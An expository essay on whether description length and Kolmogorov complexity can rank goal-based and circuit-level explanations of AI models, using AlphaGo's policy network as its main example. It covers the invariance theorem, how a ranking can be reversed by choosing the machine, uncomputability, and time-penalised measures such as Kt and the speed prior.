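# Description Length as a Way to Rank Explanations of AI Behavior, and Its Dependence on Vocabulary

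## What is measured when one explanation of a model is called shorter

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a stated language. Since the 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have used it to choose between explanations that fit the same observations, preferring the shorter one when all else is equal. AI researchers now apply the same preference to explanations of what a trained model does. Some are mentalistic accounts, which explain the model's behavior by beliefs, goals or intentions. Others are circuit-level accounts, which explain it by the model's internal parts and how they connect. The length of either kind depends on the language it is written in, and no general procedure finds the shortest possible explanation. One account may therefore be shorter than another because of something about the model, or only because of the language used.

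*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The policy network is a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Describing its goal takes only a few words: "it wants to win at the game of go". The paper concludes that a system can strongly invite a mentalistic description even if it only reacts to the current position.

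*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the network's layout, so the gap can be calculated. The first layer applies 192 filters of 5 × 5 points to 48 input planes, so it has 230,400 weights. Each of the next eleven layers has 331,776, and the last has 192. The total is about 3.9 million weights, or about 124 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The sentence about wanting has 33 characters, or 264 bits at eight bits per character.

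But 264 bits are enough only for a reader who already knows a good deal. Such a reader must know Go, to begin with. John Tromp and Bill Taylor, in *The game of Go*, state the rules in ten short sentences, fewer than a thousand characters in all, so this omission costs less than 8,000 bits. (The mechanical description has a similar gap. The 48 input planes record such things as whether a move is legal and how many stones it would capture, and something has to compute them.)

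The reader must also know what it means to want something. Orseau and colleagues define it with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a policy that nearly always picks an action with the highest expected score over time. Computing that expected score requires a planner, and they acknowledge that their agents get the planner's central equation "for free". For a game like Go, the planner could be minimax search, a short program that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming that each player always makes the best move available. Even with generous allowances, the goal, the rules and the planner together should fit into a few tens of thousands of bits, still thousands of times fewer than the weights.

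The omission that would add the most length is the step from wanting to win to the network's actual moves. Go has roughly 250^150 possible sequences of moves, so nobody can search them all, and the network does not play as a full search would. The version that Silver and colleagues trained to win beat Pachi, an amateur-level program, in 85% of games without any search of its own. A perfect player would be very unlikely to lose the other 15%. An explanation that combines "It wants to win" with perfect planning therefore predicts the wrong move in some positions, and needs corrections to reproduce the network's behavior. Specifying one move among 250 takes about 8 bits, so roughly 15 million corrections would cancel the short account's advantage. The number actually needed is unknown because nobody knows the perfect moves.

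AlphaGo's developers trained two policy networks with the same layout. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other started from the first one's weights and learned to win games against earlier versions of itself. Their lists of weights are equally long, but "it wants to win" fits only the second network. A fairer sentence for the first might be "it wants to move as a strong human would", but predicting moves from that sentence requires a description of how strong humans play, which the rules of Go do little to provide.

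### Bits, codes and programs

A code assigns each thing that one might want to describe its own string of bits, called its codeword. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses a code that assigns 0 to a, 10 to b and 11 to c. This code is prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another, so 01011 can only be read as a, b, c. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, the code would no longer be prefix-free, and 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a. The sender would then need commas to separate the codewords, and a comma is a third symbol that the count of bits does not include.

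A program can also serve as a description of what it prints before halting. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a single line of code can print, using about 350 bits at eight bits per character. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. The first sequence has a shorter description because it has a regularity that the program can use.

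Which programs are available depends on the computer. A universal machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers, and ordinary programming languages define such machines. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print x. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the programs form a prefix-free code, so that the machine can detect where each one ends.

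### Short codewords as high probabilities

Short codewords are scarce. There are only two strings of one bit and four of two bits, and in a prefix-free code every short codeword also rules out all the longer strings that begin with it. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free code with lengths L(x) exists if and only if the sum of 2^−L(x) over all x is at most 1. For the three-letter code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so shortening the codeword for b would require lengthening another.

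Quantities that are never negative and add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that code lengths and probability weights are therefore interchangeable, apart from rounding to whole bits. A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, and an outcome of probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits. For example, an outcome of probability 1/8 has a code length of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits or, with the natural logarithm, −ln(1/8) ≈ 2.08 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Orseau and colleagues report their experiments in nats.

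A preference for short explanations is therefore also a prior, the probability someone assigns to an explanation before looking at the evidence. Orseau and colleagues make this link explicit by proposing to give a mechanical description of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. Under this rule, an explanation that is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable. A gap between 264 bits and 124 million would settle the comparison before anyone had watched the network make a move, so it matters a great deal what the 264-bit count leaves out.

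Grünwald cautions that someone who uses a code need not believe that the data came from the matching distribution. He defends choosing simple hypotheses as a good strategy when data are few, and denies that this depends on simple hypotheses being more likely to be true. So "this account is shorter" can be advice about which account to work with or a claim about which account is probably right. The calculation is the same either way, but only the second is a claim about how the model works.

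### Written length, shortest length and the mechanism

People who call an explanation shorter or simpler may mean any of three quantities. Written length is the number of bits in an explanation that someone has produced, in the language they used. Shortest length is the number of bits in the shortest explanation that anyone could produce in that language. Mechanism complexity is how many parts the process being explained has, how many steps it takes, and how much memory it uses.

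Papers use "description length" for different quantities. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses it for the length of the shortest program that generates an object, which is shortest length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use it for the information in a given explanation, relative to a background theory, which is closer to written length. They call this measure "conciseness" and distinguish it from Kolmogorov complexity and from parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits. They note that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently, and they consider it an open question which measure to use in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs.

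Written length and shortest length differ when a short word stands for something that needs a long description. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* gives the example of explaining a pattern by saying "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it". The sentence is brief in English, but a program that produced the pattern by way of a witch would have to specify the witch in full. A summary of the essay for the series *Rerunning the Sequences* uses the example of lightning. Thor feels like a simpler explanation than Maxwell's equations because people do not see how complex a mind is, but the equations would be far easier to program. "Wants" in the sentence about AlphaGo is a milder case, since a bare planner is much simpler than a mind.

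A reader's comment on *Occam's Razor* defends measuring an explanation by the length of its English sentence. The commenter argues that the theory of inference from short programs does not dictate which universal language to use, and that English is a fine choice because its short words reflect what is common in our surroundings. In the commenter's view, Thor fails as an explanation because investigation found evidence against him, and the length of the theory has little to do with it. This is a strong argument, but in making it the commenter also concedes that the ranking came from the language.

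The complexity of the mechanism is another separate quantity, and in chess it can differ greatly from the length of the theory. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that minimax search is a short program, so "It plays the minimax move" is a short theory. But with about 35 legal moves per turn and games of about 80 turns, the search has to go through more than 10^123 lines of play. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from the rules alone, is an example of the reverse. Writing out one of its networks takes tens of millions of numbers, but a network of this type only multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions, layer by layer, and then stops. AlphaGo's policy network took less than five milliseconds to process a position.

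Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it favors the minimax theory however long the search would take. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a defect for their purposes and propose a measure relative to an observer with limited computing power. For someone explaining a model, the shortness of "it wants to win" is not evidence that the network contains anything simple or performs a search.

Grünwald names two difficulties in using these quantities: dependence on the syntax of the language, and uncomputability. These difficulties do not affect all three quantities equally.

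The choice of language can change written length without limit. Once the data are known, it is always possible to design a code that represents them in a single bit. A language with a one-bit word for "moves exactly as AlphaGo's policy network does" would likewise make the mechanical account shorter than the explanation in terms of what AlphaGo wants. Shortest possible length depends less on language, because the invariance theorem bounds the difference between any two universal machines by a constant that is the same for every object. That constant can still exceed the difference between two explanations, and the theorem gives little guidance for small samples. Redescribing the mechanism does not change it, since the network performs the same number of multiplications in any language. A count of the mechanism's parts does depend on language, however, because it is not always clear what counts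 as one entity, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede.

Only the shortest length is uncomputable, because no program can take arbitrary data and return the shortest program that prints them. Anyone can count the bits in a written explanation, and anyone with access to a network can count its operations. But the length of a written explanation is only an upper limit on the shortest length, and a long list of weights is a poor guide to how short a mechanical account could be. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game and the training procedure are both short to state, so a program that reran the training with its random choices fixed in advance could print the weights from a far shorter text than the list. This method does not so easily give a shorter text for AlphaGo, because its training began with 29.4 million positions from human games, and the moves in them, written out plainly at 8 bits each, take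 more bits than the weights. Counting the weights cannot settle whether a cleverer mechanical description would be shorter than both the moves and the weights.

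## Why the length depends on the choice of universal machine

The shortest mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network will usually have different lengths on different universal machines. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, limits how much the lengths on any two machines can differ.

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can imitate any other computer, some string of bits makes it behave like V: once U has read this string, it treats whatever follows as a program for V and prints what V would print. Such a string is an interpreter. If it has c bits, then for every object x

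K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program that makes V print x, so that p has K_V(x) bits. The interpreter followed by p is a program of c + K_V(x) bits that makes U print x. U's shortest program for x is therefore at most that long.

V can imitate U too, with an interpreter of d bits, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. The two complexities of x therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and d, neither of which depends on x. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), calls the length of the shortest such interpreter the emulation complexity of one machine on another. Many authors drop the label U and write of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string, by which, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains, they mean a quantity that is fixed up to a constant.

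Ignoring the difference between machines is reasonable for long data. Suppose each machine's interpreter for the other is 100,000 bits long. Description lengths on the two machines can then differ by up to 0.1 bit per bit of data for a sequence of a million bits, and by up to 0.0001 for a sequence of a billion. Some properties do not depend on the choice of machine. If no program for U can shorten any beginning of an infinite sequence by more than some fixed number of bits, the same is true for V, though the fixed number may differ.

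People mostly want to know which of two explanations is shorter. The theorem guarantees that the ranking will be the same on another machine only if the gap is large. Suppose x is shorter than y by g bits on V. On U, x may be up to c bits longer and y up to d bits shorter, so x is certain to remain the shorter one only if g is greater than c + d. If each interpreter is 100,000 bits long, c + d is 200,000, so a lead of 250,000 bits is certain to survive the change of machine, but a lead of 5,000 might not. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, calls this dependence "a fundamental problem" for its subject.

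The effect of the choice of machine depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per bit converge, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

### Reversing a ranking

Suppose that on some ordinary machine V, the shortest program that prints explanation A is 5,000 bits long, and the shortest program that prints a rival explanation B is 300 bits long. Someone who prefers A can build a new machine, W, that prints A when the input is 0 and, when the input begins with 1, runs the rest of the input on V.

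W is universal because putting a 1 in front of any program for V makes W do what V does. The shortest program for A is now 1 bit long. The shortest program for B is 301 bits long, since the only programs that print B are the old ones with a 1 in front. Everything else also takes one bit more than before. B's shortest program was 4,700 bits shorter than A's on V, but A's is 300 bits shorter than B's on W. If an explanation of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, the odds change from 2^4,700 to 1 in favor of B to 2^300 to 1 in favor of A, without any new evidence about what A and B explain.

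None of this violates the invariance theorem. W can imitate V with a one-bit interpreter, but V can imitate W only with an interpreter that prints A whenever the input is 0, which takes at least 4,999 bits. The constant in the theorem is therefore large enough to cover A's whole advantage. Every other codeword grows by only one bit because A's one-bit codeword takes up half of the total that the Kraft inequality allows, and adding one bit to each of the others fits them into the remaining half.

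Müller builds the same kind of machine around a string of a million coin tosses. When the input also consists of coin tosses, an ordinary machine prints this string with probability about 2^−1,000,000, while the rigged machine prints it with probability more than 1/2. Müller says the rigged machine looks unnatural, but the theory has no obvious way to tell it apart from the others.

The construction also works for any finite list of explanations. For example, a machine ranks four explanations in any chosen order if it outputs them, in that order, for the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 1110, and runs V on whatever input follows 1111. The description length of anything outside the list is at most four bits greater than on V. V can be any universal machine, so infinitely many machines produce each ordering. No ranking within a finite set of explanations therefore holds on all universal machines.

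Predictions are just as easy to reverse. Solomonoff's method weights each possible continuation of a sequence by the probability that a universal machine prints it from coin-toss input. Suppose someone has seen a thousand zeros, and V would print 1,001 zeros with probability 2^−20. That person can build W so that the input 0 makes it print a thousand zeros and then a one. On W, that continuation has a probability of at least 1/2, and a further zero has a probability of 2^−21. With W, the method therefore predicts a one, at odds of more than a million to one. Seeing more zeros first would not have prevented this, because the builder can count them before designing W.

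### An interpreter for goals

The two kinds of account of an AI model can be treated as two languages. In a goal language, a description specifies only a utility function, because the planner belongs to the language. In a mechanical language, a description is a program that takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns the next output, or probabilities for it. If the mechanical language can express any program, then it can express a planner. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the cost of describing an agent mechanically has a limit, which the interpreter sets. Write D for the length of the shortest mechanical description of some behavior, G for the length of the shortest goal description, and I for the length of an interpreter for the goal language. Then

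D ≤ G + I.

The goal description "it wants to win at the game of go" takes 264 bits, while AlphaGo's weights take 124 million. Suppose the rules of Go, a minimax planner and everything else needed to interpret the goal description come to 30,000 bits. Adding the 264 bits gives a mechanical description of perfect play in at most 30,264 bits. The goal description and this mechanical one can use the same list of corrections for the network's imperfect moves. However long that list is, the shortest goal description is at most 30,000 bits shorter than the shortest mechanical one. Most of the original gap came from using the weights as the mechanical description.

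The inequality does not show which account is shorter. If G is 1,000 bits and I is 30,000, then D could be 31,000 bits, 1,000 or 50. Orseau and colleagues discuss examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that fall at different points in this range. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained, so Newton's laws are a simpler explanation. For a thermostat, "make sure the temperature is close to the command" is about as simple as a rule for when to start heating.

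Comparing D with G is also odd because only G is measured in a language that supplies the planner. If the goal account has to include its planner, its length is G + I. It is then a program in the mechanical language, so it cannot be shorter than D, the length of the shortest such program. A goal account can therefore be shorter than every mechanical account only if the planner's length is not counted. A better question is whether a planner with a goal is among the shortest programs, which is true if D equals G + I for the shortest interpreter, although the answer can also change with the machine.

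The bound holds only if the mechanical language is general. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a device is a small table that gives the system's next move based on which of six kinds of cell is in front of it and which of four moves it made last. A deterministic table therefore has 24 entries, each using 2 bits to specify the next move. A planner does not fit in those 48 bits, so the bound does not apply.

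It also requires ignoring running time. Orseau and colleagues consider an alternative, the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. This prior penalizes a short interpreter that searches through every line of play, and it makes the invariance theorem much weaker. Because the goal account is still not penalized for its planner, they warn that everything may start to look like an agent. One possible remedy they suggest is to give a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ, so that a 20-bit goal counts as if it had 40 bits. This is sensible, but multiplying the length by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 would be about as easy to defend and would put some systems in a different category.

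### When more data helps

Orseau and colleagues argue that, with a prior over all programs, the bias from the choice of universal machine quickly vanishes as the record of the system's behavior gets longer. This is true if the competing accounts make different predictions. Suppose a change of machine gives one account an advantage of 10,000 bits, and each observed move favors its rival by 0.1 bit on average. After 100,000 moves the two are level, and from then on the rival is ahead. But if both accounts predict the same moves with the same probabilities, the 10,000-bit advantage remains however long the record gets.

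Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, inferred from the invariance theorem that predictions based on any two machines converge as the data grow. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter qualifies this: for any two such predictors, there are sequences on which they fail to converge. They do converge with probability 1 if the data come from a source whose probabilities a program can compute, but predictions from priors that a computer can evaluate need not converge even then.

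### The search for a natural machine

Nobody proposes to use W in practice. People write programs in languages such as Python and C, and an interpreter for one of these languages written in another is small compared with a large dataset. So perhaps the rigged machines don't matter in practice, and all reasonable languages give roughly the same ranking.

There is modest experimental support for this. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) acknowledges that the constant can lead to very different complexities for short strings. But it also reports experiments on how often different models of computation output each short string, and some of the models partly agreed, especially about the most frequent strings. It proposes identifying a set of natural models and relying on the order in which they rank strings, since the exact lengths still vary. However, ranking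 short strings is a very different task from ranking explanations of a neural network.

One could try to turn the idea into a rule: accept a machine only if an agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. The rule would exclude the machine that Müller built around a million coin tosses, because its interpreter has to contain all of them. It would not exclude a machine that someone had rigged in favor of a 300-bit explanation. That takes an interpreter of little more than 300 bits, and working interpreters between ordinary programming languages are far longer. Any limit that lets in the ordinary languages will let in the rigged machine too. (The rule also needs a reference machine to start from, and choosing one was the original problem.)

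Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He observed that a rigged machine imitates an ordinary one easily, while the ordinary one needs a long interpreter to imitate the rigged one. This suggests weighting each machine by how easily all the others imitate it. To define the weights, he used a random walk that starts at some universal machine and feeds it a random bit. The machine then behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one, just as W behaves like V after reading a 1. The walk moves to that machine, feeds it another random bit, and so on, always staying among universal machines. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies would be natural weights.

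Müller proved that the walk does not settle. His proof uses an endless chain of universal machines. The machine at position i reads i bits and then turns into the next machine in the chain, unless all i bits are zeros. The probability of moving on is 1 − 2^−i, which approaches 1 so fast that the product of these probabilities over the whole chain is about 0.29. A walk that reaches the start of the chain therefore has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever and never coming back, in which case it has no stable frequencies.

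Some smaller collections of machines do have such probabilities. But someone has to choose the collection, and Müller showed that no choice is uniquely natural. Applying the same computable permutation to the outputs of every machine in a collection that works produces a new collection that works just as well but assigns the old probabilities to different strings. Müller interprets the permutation as a renaming of what the strings describe. For example, a physicist who encodes the state of a gas could write down the particles' positions first or their velocities first.

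He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constant must fail. His proof covers only his own method, and the wider conclusion depends on the argument about renaming. But that argument is hard to escape for explanations of AI models, because someone always has to decide which string stands for which explanation.

### Choosing the language in advance

The builder of W had to know A already. Someone who must choose a machine before seeing the data cannot tailor it to the data in this way. On any machine, there are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million n-bit strings have a program that saves more than 20 bits. If a machine chosen beforehand shortens the data by thousands of bits, the data almost certainly did not come from coin tosses.

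Fixing the language early is worthwhile, but it does not make the language neutral. Two researchers could each choose a language in good faith before looking at a network. If one language has a built-in planner and the other has built-in neural network operations, the researchers may well rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Both may have found a real regularity in the network's behavior, but they would have no common measure of which description is simpler.

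Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as "a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for an objective alternative. In his later writings, as Sterkenburg recounts, he came to see that choice as a subjective but unavoidable way of including prior information.

In a theorem published in 2013, Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showed that choosing a universal machine in Solomonoff's theory is equivalent to choosing a prior over hypotheses, provided that programs can approximate both the prior and the hypotheses from below. Sterkenburg uses the theorem against a popular argument for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The argument is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because Solomonoff's method favors sequences with short programs and provably converges on the right probabilities in essentially every case.

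"Essentially every case" means every case in which a program can approximate the source of the data. Once the choice of machine is treated as a choice of prior, favoring short programs also just means assuming that the source is of this kind. So the argument shows that a method that assumes such a source will succeed if there is one. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument gives no independent support to simplicity.

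The bound on the method's errors supports this reading. The method's total expected loss over all its predictions exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true source by at most −log₂ of the weight the method initially gave that source. If one machine gives the true source a weight of 2^−100, the limit is 100 bits. If another gives it 2^−10,100, the limit is 10,100 bits. Both limits are finite, so the method converges with either machine, even though the source is simple on one and complicated on the other. The same bound holds for any countable set of hypotheses and any positive weights, including weights unrelated to length.

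If the true source has a short description on the chosen machine, the guarantee about early mistakes is better, but Solomonoff's theory provides no way to choose such a machine. Sterkenburg does not extend this criticism to the minimum description length principle, which uses ideas from the theory but does not depend on computability in the same way. The criticism does apply to anyone who believes "it wants to win" because that account is short on some universal machine. They are assuming that networks tend to do things that are short to describe on that machine, and only evidence about networks can support that assumption.

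## Why the shortest description cannot be computed

Two researchers who agree on a universal machine may still be unable to find the shortest description of a network's behavior. They could run every program, shortest first, until one prints the right output, but some programs never halt, and no program can always determine which ones (the halting problem). If a short program has been running for a year, the researchers may have no way to know whether it will eventually print the right output or run forever.

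No method can always find the shortest description, even one that avoids running the programs. The proof grew out of Berry's paradox, which Bertrand Russell published early in the twentieth century and credited to G. G. Berry. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) states the paradox in terms of syllables. English has a limited number of syllables, so only finitely many numbers can be described in twenty syllables or fewer, and some smallest number cannot. But the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

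### From the paradox to a proof

The English version of the puzzle relies on a loose notion of description, which can be made exact by using programs as descriptions. Suppose some program computes K, the Kolmogorov complexity of any string it receives. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity is at least n. Such a string exists for every n, because there are infinitely many strings but fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits.

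The second program consists of the first program, a few lines of search code and the number n. Suppose everything except n takes 100,000 bits. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits, or about 40 if the program also has to mark where the number ends. So a program of about 100,040 bits prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction at a large enough n, because n grows far faster than the number of bits needed to write it.

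*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) proves the stronger result that a program that never gives a wrong value of K can give a value for only finitely many strings. Computing K is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem, because a solution to either problem could be used to solve the other (*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, 2010).

No program can always determine which of two explanations has the lower complexity, even though ranking them doesn't require knowing either complexity exactly. Suppose such a program existed. A short search program could use it to go through all the n-bit strings, keep the more complex string at each comparison, and print the one left at the end. That string has a complexity of at least n, because there are too few programs shorter than n bits to print all 2^n strings. But the search program needs only the comparison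 program, a few lines of code and n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which gives the same contradiction as before.

No program can reliably pick the more complex of two strings, even if it only has to be right when the gap is large, say more than a million bits. A researcher might settle for such a program, since only large gaps are certain to survive a change of machine. Suppose one existed and compared every pair of n-bit strings, with the string it judged more complex winning each comparison. Let x be the string with the most wins. If x lost to some string y, then x must have beaten a third string that beat y, since otherwise y would have more wins than x. Each of those two results can be wrong by at most a million bits, so x is at most two million bits less complex than the most complex n-bit string. If n is three million, the most complex string has complexity at least three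 million, so x has complexity at least one million. But a program of roughly 100,000 bits could run the comparisons and print x, which is a contradiction because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

These proofs show that every comparison program fails on some strings, but not that it fails on any particular pair of explanations somebody has written down. For a single pair, either a trivial program that always prints "the first" or one that always prints "the second" is right, but it is difficult to know which.

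### What a search can show

The length of a written explanation is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that lowers this limit automatically. The procedure keeps starting new programs, runs all of them a little at a time so that none can block the others, and records the shortest one that has printed the right string so far.

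Given unlimited time, this procedure reaches K, but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Vitányi also shows that for any fixed time limit, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

Vitányi reports that a program can turn any n-bit string into a list of roughly n² candidates, at least one of which is a description within a fixed number of bits of the shortest. For a 1,000-bit string, this narrows the search from 2^1000 candidates to about a million. The program does not identify which candidate is that description. Running them all reveals some that print the string, but any that have not yet halted might still print it.

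Another approach is to count how often small machines print a given short string, since strings with short programs tend to appear often. Vitányi considers this problematic because the theorem that links frequency to complexity holds only up to a constant. He expects that constant to be much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in these experiments are probably below 20 bits.

Lower bounds are much harder to obtain. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) points out that no algorithm can compute a lower bound on K, except one that never exceeds some constant. This leaves open whether a mathematician could prove a lower bound for one particular string.

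Chaitin's 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox* explains why a formal system can prove that a string has a complexity of at least N only when N is below some limit. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a program can check any proof, and the argument assumes that the system proves only true statements. The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of size until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of at least N, and then prints that string. The program consists of the proof checker and the number N, so its length is log₂ N plus a constant. If N is large enough, the program is far shorter than N bits, so printing the string would contradict the proof. Therefore no such proof exists, and the program searches forever. All but finitely many strings have complexities above the system's limit, but the system cannot prove this of any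 of them.

The limit is fairly low. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates it at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices of formal theory and machine. Someone who tosses a coin 200,000 times will almost certainly get a string whose shortest program is longer than the limit, since the chance of getting one with a program shorter than 100,000 bits is less than 2^−100,000. Yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that the string's shortest program is longer than the limit.

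The limit also depends on the programming language, as *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) notes. For example, a language that requires a million zeros before every program adds a million bits to the complexity of every string. It is then easy to prove that every string needs at least a million bits, but this doesn't help rank two explanations, because both gain the same million.

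### Showing that a rival has nothing shorter

Someone can show that a goal account of a network is short by writing it out and checking that it predicts the network's moves. To show that every mechanical account is longer, they would need a lower bound on the length of such accounts, and these results rule out a general method for finding one. Someone who has found a compact circuit faces the same problem if they claim that no description in terms of goals is as short.

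AlphaGo's list of weights gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest mechanical account, and a complete written goal account would give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest goal account. The gap between these limits reflects how far people have managed to shorten each account. It doesn't limit the gap between the shortest descriptions, which could be smaller or could favor the other account.

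Proving that a particular account is the shortest would be even harder. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program produces the same output, and reports that proving an N-bit program elegant takes N bits of axioms. If a goal, the rules of Go and a planner together take about 30,000 bits, proving that no shorter program plays perfect Go would take about 30,000 bits of axioms.

People can have strong evidence for a lower bound on description length when they know where the data came from. Suppose a developer trains a network to recite a million coin tosses. If the description language was fixed before the tosses, almost certainly no full description of what the network does is much shorter than a million bits. But this bound applies to both mentalistic and circuit-level accounts, so it cannot be used to rank one above the other.

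### Which limit matters in practice

The shortest description is uncomputable only in languages where some descriptions run forever. If every description halts, a researcher can in principle try all the shorter ones and know when the search is over. The small tables that Orseau and colleagues used as mechanical descriptions always halt. So do most circuit-level accounts, because a network like AlphaGo's performs a fixed number of operations and stops.

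The search is impractical in these languages because there are too many candidates. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years to test them all, roughly three times the age of the universe. An explanation of a real network is likely to take at least thousands of bits.

In real disputes about AI models, the size of the search matters much more than uncomputability. If researchers had a device that solved the halting problem but kept their current computers, they would know which programs to skip but would still have far too many left to run. Suppose instead that they had no such device, but had a computer fast enough to run every program up to some generous length for a trillion steps each. They would find nearly every short explanation that anyone could use, because an explanation that needs more than a trillion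 steps to predict one move is of little use to a person.

Uncomputability matters to anyone who claims to have proved that no shorter account exists, or who hopes to build a tool that certifies this for any network. It doesn't justify giving up the search, since further search can still shorten an account. Because the search is always incomplete, comparing the lengths of two accounts partly measures how much effort went into shortening each one. If a team has spent a year shortening the goal account and an afternoon on the circuit account, finding that the goal account is shorter is weak evidence about the network.

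Shortening an explanation does not always improve it. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* studies descriptions that first state a model of the data and then use the model to state the data. As a search finds shorter and shorter descriptions of this kind, their models can alternate between good and bad. Steady improvement is guaranteed only if each model is itself written in the shortest possible way, and in general nobody can verify this.

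People often replace K with the length of a compressed file. Vitányi defends this for natural data, assuming that such data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. A short program can print those digits, but an ordinary compressor treats them much like random ones. The moves of a perfect game player may be similar. A short planner can generate them, but a compressor with no information about the game might barely shorten them.

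### Charging for time

A different response is to change the quantity. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) names a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that is computable, Leonid Levin's Kt. It charges each program for its running time as well as its length. For a string x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ t,

where ℓ is the length in bits of a program that prints x and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

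This makes the search finite. Suppose a program with a score of B is known. A program of ℓ bits can beat it only if it halts in fewer than 2^(B−ℓ) steps, so the search can discard any program still running after that. By the Kraft inequality, the time limits for all programs of a prefix-free machine add up to at most 2^B steps. If B is 100, that is again about 10^30 steps. Kt is therefore computable in principle but impractical to compute in most cases of interest.

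Counting computation time also changes rankings. A goal is short to state, but turning it into actions can take an enormous amount of computation. Minimax search in chess goes through more than 10^123 lines of play, which adds about 410 bits to the planner's score. A rival program that is 300 bits longer but finds the same moves in a billion steps has only 30 bits added for time. The planner is therefore ahead by 300 bits on length alone but behind by 80 bits on Kt.

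For Go, with about 250^150 sequences of moves, Kt adds about 1,195 bits for the time a full search would take. A list of the network's weights takes 124 million bits, so Kt would still rank this impossible search far ahead of the network's own calculation. A larger penalty for time, such as one bit per thousand steps, would put the search far behind. How steps are converted to bits is therefore one more choice that affects the ranking. Kt also depends on the choice of machine, because a machine can be built to print a favored explanation quickly from a one-bit input.

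The speed prior turns the same idea into probabilities. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets the weight 2^−ℓ/t. Orseau and colleagues used this prior for mechanical descriptions but did not penalize agents for planning, so they had to double the penalty on agents' goals by hand.

Without the adjustment, almost everything looks like an agent. Take a system whose mechanical description is a program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2^40 steps. The running time adds 40 bits, for a total of 1,040. The same system can be described as an agent whose goal is to do whatever that program would do. Stating this goal takes perhaps 1,010 bits, and the computation adds none. The agent account's total is 30 bits lower, although it is only the mechanical account in different words. The same rewording works for any program that runs long enough. Counting the goal's length twice raises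 the agent account's total to 2,020 bits, so the mechanical account again has the lower total.

But the doubling also affects systems that actually plan. Suppose a system's shortest mechanical description consists of a 40,000-bit goal and a 20,000-bit planner, with another 1,000 bits for running time. The mechanical account totals 61,000 bits and the agent account 80,000, so the rule classifies the system as a device. If the goal took 10,000 bits, the totals would be 31,000 and 20,000, and the system would be classified as an agent even though its planner was the same. Under this rule, a complicated goal therefore counts as evidence against having goals. Including planning time in the agent account would remove the trick more directly, but the amount added would then depend on which planning method one assumes.

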